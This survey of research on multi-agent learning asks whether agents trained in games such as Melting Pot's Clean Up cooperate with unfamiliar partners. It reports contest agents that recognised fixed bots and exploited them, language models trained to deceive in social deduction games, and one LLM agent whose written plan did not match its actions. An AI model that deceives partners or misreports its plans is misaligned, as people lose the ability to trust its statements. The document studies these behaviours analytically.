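Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the recorded partner plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The best response is to play paper every round, which earns an average of $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ points per round. Against a new partner that plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, the same policy loses an average of 0.4 per round. An agent that plays each option at random a third of the time averages 0 against any partner.

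Equal mixing is the equilibrium strategy of rock-paper-scissors. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average return, called the value of the game, against any opponent. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. An agent that mixes equally forgoes the 0.4 points it could have won from the opponent that favours rock, but a competent opponent would not play so predictably.

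Coordination games offer much less, as the lever game showed. If an agent has no information about which of $k$ equally good conventions its partner follows, it chooses the same one with probability $1/k$. With three colours to choose from and 1 point for a match, it averages a third of a point.

If the game repeats, the best way to reach agreement depends on how the partner tries to reach it. An agent that copies its partner's last choice will match a partner that never changes colour from the second round on. But if the partner copies too, and they start on different colours, they swap every round and never match. An agent that copies only half the time would have about an even chance of matching such a partner each round until they settle, but it would be slower to match a partner that never changes.

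In mixed-motive games, players may also disagree about which agreement is fair. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Each might earn 3 points if they go together to their own favourite, 2 if they go together to the other, and nothing if they go separately. An agent that learned with partners who gave way will insist on its favourite, and if a new partner also insists, both earn nothing.

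| Game | Highest average return the agent can guarantee | Return with a well-matched partner |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 0, if both play the equilibrium |
| Matching one of three colours | 1/3 | 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1.2 | 2 or 3 |

The 1.2 comes from choosing the favourite concert 40% of the time, which earns $0.4 \times 3$ if the partner goes there and $0.6 \times 2$ if the partner goes to the other concert. In the two games where the agent can gain from cooperating, playing safe earns it much less than it could have earned.

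The zero-sum guarantee applies only to two players, or to two teams that each act as one. With three or more players, the others can work together against an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium. Most Melting Pot games have about eight players.

### What the recordings must cover

To find a zero-sum equilibrium, an offline learner needs data that meets Cui and Du's coverage condition, which is that each player's equilibrium strategy is recorded against everything the other player might do. In a one-move game where each player has ten actions and the equilibrium uses one action each, the data must include 19 of the 100 action combinations. Rock-paper-scissors needs all nine because its equilibrium uses every action.

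Recordings of games against the rock-lover would meet this condition, provided the recorded player also varied its choices. But the standard algorithms discussed earlier would still learn to play paper, because they choose whatever worked best with the recorded partners. To find the equilibrium, a learner also needs a record of what the partner did and a way to work out what a better partner would do. In Melting Pot, a rival often acts outside the agent's observation window, so recordings of what one player saw may not be enough.

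The condition is much harder to meet in a large mixed-motive game, so Nguyen and Wellman look for strategies that are likely to be close to an equilibrium, without trying to confirm one. They measure closeness by regret, which here means the most a player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

Their method, COffeE-PSRO, begins by training several networks on the recordings to predict how the game unfolds. These networks then replace the game. The method keeps a list of strategies for the players, works out a mixture of those found so far, trains a new strategy to do well against that mixture, and adds it to the list. Each new strategy maximises

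$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(\bar r_t - \lambda \rho_t\big)\right],$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average reward that the networks predict at step $t$ and $\rho_t$ is the largest disagreement between any two of them. Strong disagreement usually means that the recordings contain little about that situation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for going there.

In some practice episodes, the partner acts at random and the new strategy learns only to keep the disagreement low. This favours strategies for which the data also cover the partner's alternatives. Those data are needed to tell whether the partner would gain by breaking an agreement. The method also uses a pessimistic estimate of regret when it chooses its mixtures.

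Nguyen and Wellman tested this on a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of items. Neither knows what the items are worth to the other. They take turns making offers, and both get nothing if ten turns pass without a deal. The recordings came either from random play or from a mixture of five equilibrium strategies that an online method had found. The table compares the average regret (lower is better) of COffeE-PSRO with that of an earlier method that lacks its caution and a version of that earlier method that mixes in a clone of the recorded players.

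| Recorded games | COffeE-PSRO | Earlier method | Earlier method with clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, random play | 4.23 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 2,000, random play | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.83 |
| 500, equilibrium play | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| 2,000, equilibrium play | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.92 |

Caution helped in most cases, though simple cloning did slightly better with only 500 random games. More surprisingly, the clone lowered the earlier method's regret when the recorded play was random and raised it when the play was good, even though cloning usually does best with good recordings.

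This is because a mixture of several equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose half the recorded pairs in Bach or Stravinsky always go to Bach and the other half always go to Stravinsky. Each player does well with its own partner, because both go to the same concert and earn 3 and 2, an average of 2.5 per player. A clone trained on the whole pool chooses each concert half the time, so two clones choose the same one only half the time and average 1.25 each.

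The same problem limits how much a low-regret solution helps an agent that meets strangers. An equilibrium strategy is a best response to a partner playing the same equilibrium, but a stranger may be playing a different one. Nguyen and Wellman measured regret and did not test held-out partners. Their results show that an offline learner can find fairly stable agreements in a small bargaining game, but not whether those agreements would suit a new partner.

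### Training agents to care about the group

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained agents through live play and tested them with new partners in the same games. They also tested whether agents do better with strangers if they learn to maximise the group's reward. For each of three algorithms, they trained an ordinary version on its own reward and a "prosocial" version on the average reward of all players. They left out the zero-sum games, where that average is always zero.

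Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE scored about as well as the selfish versions in training but scored closer to random play in the test. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

This explanation covers two problems. With the Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, hunting stag beside a defector gives the pair an average of 1 point each (0 and 2), while hunting hare gives 2. A prosocial agent that had practised with defectors would hunt hare, so the problem in this game is a lack of experience. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives the pair an average of 2 points each (0 and 4), compared with 1 for mutual defection. A prosocial agent would keep cooperating there even if it knew its partner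 would defect. It would maximise its training reward but still get a low score, because Melting Pot counts only the focal players' points.

The overall pattern had exceptions. In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents learned policies that were clearly better than random play. But in the Chemistry games, these agents did badly even in training, probably because an agent that shares everyone's reward gets credit for work it didn't do. As in the cooking games, low test scores there are poor evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar partners.

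Leibo and colleagues also measured the returns of the background players, who were strangers to the agents, in scenarios where focal players did not outnumber them. On average, background players earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken they earned much more, though their returns were slightly less evenly distributed. The prosocial agents' cooperation therefore benefited the strangers but not the agents themselves, so whether it transferred depends on whose returns are counted.

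The competitive games in these experiments don't show easy transfer either. In Capture the Flag and the eight-player version of Running with Scissors, which is based on rock-paper-scissors, agents earned far less than exploiters trained in the test scenarios. But that comparison can be unfair to a competitive agent. Against the rock-lover, the equilibrium strategy of mixing equally earns 0, the same as random play, while an exploiter earns 0.4, so the equilibrium strategy would score zero on Melting Pot's scale. Running with Scissors is more complicated, since players have to collect items and can watch what their opponents pick up, but a low score there could still partly reflect safe play.

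Capture the Flag and King of the Hill allow a fairer comparison. In both games, some scenarios give the agent familiar teammates and unfamiliar opponents, while others give it unfamiliar teammates. If agents fell further short of what a well-adapted agent could earn in the second group, that would be evidence that cooperation transfers less well than competition within a single game.

### Cooperation among copies in the 2023 contest

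The 2023 Melting Pot contest also tested agents with new partners in familiar games. The games were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues gave teams 22 public scenarios to work with and ranked the teams on 51 new ones. Teams could train their agents by any method or write the agents' rules by hand. For ten days, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and adjust their entries, so the test was not completely blind.

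The winning team hand-wrote a separate set of rules for each game. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. Among eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues analysed closely, the winner was the weakest at the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a low-ranked entry was the best at Allelopathic Harvest. Since all four games are mixed-motive, these differences can't show whether competition transfers better than cooperation.

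In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents identified background players by how they used the beam that claims walls. The agents started with a fixed routine of turning and firing this beam, so any neighbour that did not do the same had to be a background player. They could also count shots. The agents fired the beam only to greet players they had not seen before, and there were only eight other players, so any player that fired it more than eight times had to be a background player. In one contest episode, two focal agents knocked out the only background player and then shared the territory.

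Something similar happened in Clean Up, in a scenario where background players start cleaning once a focal agent does. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, got the background players to clean, and then went back to eating apples. The winner's cleaners also had a rule to leave the river if they saw two or three other players there.

These agents cooperated mainly with copies of themselves. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, especially when the teams' agents followed hand-written rules. An entry could therefore do well among unfamiliar players by identifying them and treating them as rivals. The contest's ranking is evidence of success with new partners, but we would also need the background players' returns to tell how much of that success came from cooperating with them.

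### Language-model agents among strangers

The organisers' next contest, held in 2024, used agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five games played in text, including haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. The final test used new partners and variations on the same five games, with different settings and numbers of players.

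Every entry used Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The 25 teams wrote only the code around the model, such as memory and instructions, and did not train its weights. The contest therefore involved neither offline learning nor live practice in the usual sense, though teams could revise their code after seeing how it performed in the public scenarios.

The average entry scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" baseline. Entries did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

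These results fit the idea that cooperation with strangers is hard, but they don't show that competition would have been easier, because the contest had no purely competitive games for comparison. Also, in the published description of the five games, only the pub game calls for coordination and only the reality show calls for following conventions, so a low score on either demand could reflect other features of that game.

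It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from new partners. Several participants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had scored much higher in the public scenarios, which suggests that the participants had fitted their code too closely to those scenarios. But the settings had changed as well as the partners, and the model sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. A stronger model might have done considerably better with the same code.

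### Training language models on social games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the models themselves and tested them with both new games and a new opponent. In these games, a hidden side tries to escape detection by the majority. They trained the models on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, and held out Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon.

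Training had two stages. In the first, which was offline, the models learned to imitate the winners' turns in 292 recorded games, a form of behavioural cloning. In the second, the model practised live against Gemma-3-27B and was rewarded for winning. It played one seat, and fixed copies of the first-stage model played its teammates.

For He and colleagues' main model, Qwen3-4B, imitation raised the win rate against Gemma on the three training games from 33.3% to 56.7%, and live practice raised it to 81.1%. On the held-out games, imitation made no significant difference (38.6% before, 39.7% after), while live practice raised the win rate to 54.4%. The held-out gain did not last when they repeated the training. The second model reached 51.4% but had fallen back to 38.1% by the point in training at which the first model scored 54.4%.

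They also tested the main model against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. The table gives its win rates over all six games, separately for each side.

| Side | Opponent | No training | After imitation | After live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Familiar | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | New | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Familiar | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | New | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

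The model gained about 16 points from live practice against both opponents when it played for the majority. When it played for the hidden side, it gained 22.5 points against the familiar opponent and nothing against the new one. Each figure comes from 360 games, which is enough to detect a gain of 22 points but could miss a gain of a few points.

The majority has to share information and coordinate its votes, while the hidden side has to deceive. The weaker transfer on the hidden side may come from how the model was trained, rather than from a general difference between cooperation and competition. The model practised against one fixed opponent, Gemma, so on the hidden side it may have learned tricks that worked on Gemma in particular, just as an agent that practises against an opponent who favours rock learns to play paper. The zero-sum guarantee might lead one to expect competition to transfer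 better, but it applies to equilibrium strategies, and nothing in this training aimed at an equilibrium.

The majority's result doesn't test cooperation with strangers either, because one model played every seat on its team and so its teammates were copies of itself. The two teams were also competing with each other. The comparison does show that skill at finding a hidden opponent carried over to a new opponent better than skill at hiding did. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for finding hidden opponents. A policy trained live to identify wolves won at least 90% of its games against several models that had not been its immediate training opponent. Those tests changed only the wolves, so they didn't test cooperation with new teammates.

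The imitation stage is closer to the offline problem. Averaged over both sides, it raised the win rate from 36% to 48% against Gemma and from 29% to 39% against the new opponent, so most of the benefit carried over. But the gain was in a language model that had already learned a great deal about people and games from text. An agent trained only on recordings of Clean Up would lack that background. *Molten Pot*'s abstract doesn't break its results down by game, so it doesn't show whether such an agent copes better with new rivals or new allies.

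## What does a score with held-out partners prove about social reasoning?

The winning entry in the 2023 Melting Pot contest gives some reason to doubt the 2021 statement by Leibo and colleagues that solutions to the problems in Melting Pot "seem to require agents that understand trust, generosity, and forgiveness". The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the entry's hand-written rules for Clean Up, in which the two agents nearest the water start as cleaners and most of the others only pick apples. A cleaner that has left to pick apples returns to the river once it has seen no apples for three steps. This rule should work reasonably well among free-riders, because the apples soon run out and the cleaner goes back to the river. An agent can follow it without knowing whether its partners are generous or selfish.

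A score measures how much an agent earned with new partners. Researchers have to rule out other explanations to find out whether the agent earned it by working out what those partners were like.

### Other explanations for high and low scores

An agent can score well because its partners complete most of the task, as the most capable cooks did in the kitchens of Jing and colleagues. It can also score well if the new partners behave much like the recorded ones, or if one fixed policy suits them all, as always defecting suits both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. In the contest's Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's agents had a fixed preference for one kind of resource, whoever they met, but that particular preference wasn't enough to score well, since this was one of the entry's weak games.

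Low scores can have equally ordinary causes. One of the contest's top six teams wanted its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to recognise one another by turning blue, an unpopular colour. It discovered on the last day that it had mixed up the codes for red and blue, and blamed this for its poor result. An agent may also fail to recognise what is in its image of the game, though fine detail doesn't seem to matter much in the contest games. The organisers found no significant difference in performance when they shrank the image from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11.

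An offline learner may score poorly with held-out partners because its recordings were poor, or because it copes badly with anything new, as Mediratta and colleagues found in games without partners. The test scenario may also be harder for everyone.

### Controls that separate the explanations

The following table shows invented returns, measured in apples per player. In both experiments, an agent earns 80 with its training partners and 50 with new ones. The other policies all play with the new partners.

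| Policy | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agent, training partners | 80 | 80 |
| Tested agent, new partners | 50 | 50 |
| Trained on recordings of the test scenario | 54 | 76 |
| Behaviour policy in those recordings | 55 | 75 |
| Trained by live practice in the test scenario | 58 | 80 |
| Told the partner's type | 51 | 72 |
| Denied sight of its partners | 47 | 48 |

Write $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ for the tested agent's two returns, and $T$ for the return of the policy trained on recordings of the test scenario. Then

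$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}} = (J_{\text{train}} - T) + (T - J_{\text{test}}).$$

The first part is roughly the difference in difficulty between the two scenarios, and the second is the loss from never having met the partners. In Experiment 1, difficulty accounts for 26 of the 30 lost apples and unfamiliar partners for 4. In Experiment 2, difficulty accounts for 4 and unfamiliar partners for 26. The comparison is fair only if both policies use the same algorithm and equal amounts of recorded play.

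A low $T$ doesn't prove that the scenario is hard, because the recordings may be poor. In Experiment 1, the learner did about as well as the player it learned from. If that player had earned 75, the learner would have failed to learn from good examples. The score of the policy with live practice helps show whether better play was possible. That policy earned only 58, so the scenario seems to be hard. If it had earned 90, poor recordings would be the more likely explanation.

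The policy that was given its partner's type helps to explain the social loss in Experiment 2. It earned 22 more apples than the agent that had to infer the type, so most of the loss came from failing to recognise the partner. This control works only if the label is informative about new partners. A policy trained with reciprocity thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 can probably make some use of a threshold of 3, but a new label such as "type 7" would give it no information about how the partner behaves.

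In the same experiment, the policy that couldn't see its partners did almost as well as the tested agent. This suggests that the agent made little use of what it saw its partners do. The experimenter should hide the partners throughout training, because a policy used to seeing them may play badly when they disappear. In Clean Up, even this policy could respond to a shortage of apples by cleaning the river, much as the contest winner's agents did. An agent can therefore adjust to its partners' effects on the environment without observing the partners.

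This control also helps interpret high scores. If an agent scores 0.90 with new partners and a policy that can't see its partners scores 0.88, the agent's score is little evidence of social reasoning.

*Molten Pot* already provides much of what researchers need for two of these controls. One is a policy trained on the test scenario's recordings, as in Setting 1. The other is the behaviour policy's return, which researchers can calculate by adding up the rewards in those recordings. They would have to train the other control policies separately.

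### Cooperation or exploitation?

An agent that understands its partners well may use what it learns against them. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they measure by the total return of all players. But the contest ranked entries by focal return alone. Although the organisers chose scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals and promote welfare at the same time, an agent could still score well at its partners' expense.

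Suppose three focal agents play Clean Up with four background players. The table gives invented results for two focal populations.

| | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| Return per focal player | 60 | 60 |
| Return per background player | 60 | 15 |
| Total return | 420 | 240 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.32 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 if one player in a large group earns everything. Melting Pot would give X and Y the same score, although Y's partners earn a quarter as much as X's.

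Low background returns alone don't prove exploitation. The generous players in Clean Up would earn little with almost anyone. It would be fairer to compare these returns with what the same background players earn when a reference policy takes the focal places. Equal returns can also mislead, since all the players might earn nothing.

A third measure is how much of a shared resource is left. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so a group can earn a lot early and leave the orchard bare. Measuring the resource throughout the episode is best, because even cooperative players have no reason to leave apples at the end.

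### Changing the rules as well as the partners

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used several of these measures to test eight language models in altered versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In the altered Clean Up, an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order to make something that works on the pollution. Only seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs do anything, and the agents don't know which, so there are about 58 million possible sets of rules. In the altered Commons Harvest, hidden rules determine how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its reward and how fast it grows back.

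The map and rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each, then change for the next episode. Unlike agents in Melting Pot, the agents therefore have to learn an unfamiliar game while also dealing with other players. The models' weights are fixed, but the agents keep notes from one trial to the next.

In Clean Up, almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but much of this improvement had little to do with adapting to partners. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, spent 31% of their steps exploring in the first trial and 1% in later ones. They ate their first apple at step 157 in the first trial and at step 47 on average in later trials. A return that rises with experience is therefore weak evidence of social adaptation if the agents are also learning the rules.

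To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is player $i$'s share of the work. It is 5 if five players clean equally and 1 if one player does everything. It fell over the trials for nearly every model, which could reflect either a sensible division of labour or free-riding. The total amount of cleaning helps to tell these apart. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept cleaning a lot, and their returns held up or rose. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less and earned less, which looks more like free-riding.

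Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one game. In Clean Up, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. It earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, so the total alone would not have shown how unevenly the cleaning and rewards were divided.

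Guo and colleagues conclude that Claude gave up some of its own return to sustain the public good, but they compare its return with what it earned among copies of itself, not with what it would have earned by free-riding in the mixed group. In a separate test, they gave copies of GPT-6-Luna selfish or cooperative instructions. A lone cooperator among selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did when nobody cooperated, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. Claude's cleaning might therefore have been in its own interest. A better test would replace Claude with an agent that never cleans and keep the same partners and hidden rules.

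In Commons Harvest, no team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Of the models playing with their own copies, Claude Opus 5.5 preserved the orchard longest, but it lost this advantage in the mixed group. It explained in one note that "apples held back mostly go to others". A network trained only on recordings of play wouldn't provide such notes. They are useful evidence about reasoning, but they don't always match what an agent does. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent wrote a plan to clean part of the river in the next trial, then cleared no waste.

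These results come from only three sets of hidden rules per game, and none of the agents learned from recordings of the games.

### Inferring abilities from contest scores

Tešić and colleagues tried to infer from the 2023 contest's scores which social abilities the entries had. They started from the organisers' labels, which mark whether each of the 51 held-out scenarios makes any of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They removed duplicates and kept only demands that went with lower scores. This left seven, and for each entry they then fitted the model

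$$\text{expected score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j \\ \rho & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$, the base chance, represents how well the entry does when a demand is absent. Because the model multiplies these numbers, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. The table gives the estimates for two entries.

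| Entry | Base chance | Visiting | Convention-following | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.837 | 0.974 | 0.570 | 0.416 |
| Team 4, entry 17 | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.698 | 0.834 |

The model multiplies seven factors, so a small difference between the two base chances becomes a larger difference in the predicted score. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, it predicts a score of $0.837^7 = 0.29$ for Team 1's entry and 0.22 for Team 4's. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the order reverses, with predictions of 0.14 for Team 1's entry and 0.23 for Team 4's.

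Tešić and colleagues found that higher scorers tended to have higher base chances across all the entries they profiled, though some lower scorers had higher estimates for convention-following and reciprocity. They suggest that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. This is plausible, but a high base chance could also reflect general skill at the games.

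The model predicted scores better than a simple average for most entries, though two black-box methods were slightly more accurate. Tešić and colleagues profiled only entries for which the model explained more than 25% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation in a profiled entry's scores could be unexplained. They averaged scores over blocks of five episodes and used 80% of the blocks to fit the model and 20% to test it. With up to 16 blocks per scenario, a random split would put nearly every scenario in both the fitting and test data. The test would then measure how well the model predicts more episodes of familiar scenarios, not new scenarios.

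The contest organisers' analysis was closer to a test with new scenarios, because it used one average score per scenario and held out a tenth of the data. Predicting each entry's average gave a mean squared error of 0.042, compared with 0.025 for an ability model and 0.012 for a black-box method. But the inputs to these models also included which of the four games each scenario came from. The model from Tešić and colleagues did not include the game, so a low estimate for reciprocity could mean that an entry was bad at the games in which reciprocity matters. They acknowledge this problem, and that some demands appear in only a few scenarios.

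### How many partners and training runs?

Researchers can run thousands of test episodes, but these don't make up for having few partners. Suppose an agent's true score varies between partner populations with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, between training runs with $\sigma_s$, and between episodes with $\sigma_e$. With $P$ populations, $S$ training runs and $N$ episodes for each combination, the standard error of the average score is roughly

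$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PSN}}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard deviations are 0.2 across populations, 0.05 across runs and 0.3 across episodes. With three populations, five runs and 100 episodes for each combination, the standard error is 0.118. Running 10,000 episodes instead of 100 makes almost no difference, but using 12 populations instead of three reduces the standard error to 0.062. Populations from the same training run may behave alike, so they shouldn't count as fully independent.

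Researchers need a good sample of partners to claim that an agent can deal with new partners in general. In *Molten Pot*, a split that isolates one social change may have only a few test populations per game. The number of populations matters less if the question is only how well an agent does with the partners tested, or which of two algorithms does better with them.

Researchers also often train each algorithm only a few times. *RPM* (2022), a method for improving generalisation in Melting Pot, had three training runs, and the methods it was compared with had four. The 2023 contest collected more data, running most entries for 80 episodes in each scenario, and the top teams' confidence intervals barely overlapped. When the organisers dropped the best and worst quarters of the episodes, the ranking held but the teams' scores were much closer. The leaders' advantage therefore came partly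 from unusually good or bad episodes.

Weak comparisons have already caused problems in offline research on cooperative teams. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) compares simple algorithms, trained on datasets from earlier papers, with the scores published in those papers. With ten training runs per dataset and no tuning for individual scenarios, the simple algorithms matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. A "match" includes cases where a statistical test found no significant difference, which is more likely with few runs. Still, the simple algorithms often beat the more complicated methods by a wide margin.

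They also looked closely at five leading papers, all of which used a multi-agent version of CQL as a comparison, though the details differed greatly between papers. No StarCraft map appeared in all five, and the papers that reported their number of training runs used only five. In an experiment of their own, a CQL-based method did better than behavioural cloning after 25,000 training steps but worse after 50,000. Someone with access to the game could stop training at the better point, but with only offline data, there may be no way to tell when that is.

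None of those datasets tested unfamiliar partners, but the same problems could affect *Molten Pot*. If its four algorithms do badly, better implementations of the same methods might still do well. A ranking based on a few runs could also change with more runs.

### Do the bots stand in for people?

Agapiou and colleagues describe Melting Pot partly as a way to simulate questions of human compatibility. When Google DeepMind (2021) announced the suite, it gave human users as an example of the unfamiliar individuals that agents might meet. But designers don't compare the background players with people when they train and check them.

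In the cooking experiments of Carroll and colleagues, Strouse and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, results with artificial partners predicted results with people fairly well. But the partners shared the agent's reward, so these studies provide little evidence about games in which people can exploit one another.

People may also react to exploitation differently from the bots. The contest trick of getting background players to clean and then going back to eating apples can work every time, because the bots' weights are fixed and they start each episode afresh. A person would probably notice after a game or two and stop cleaning.
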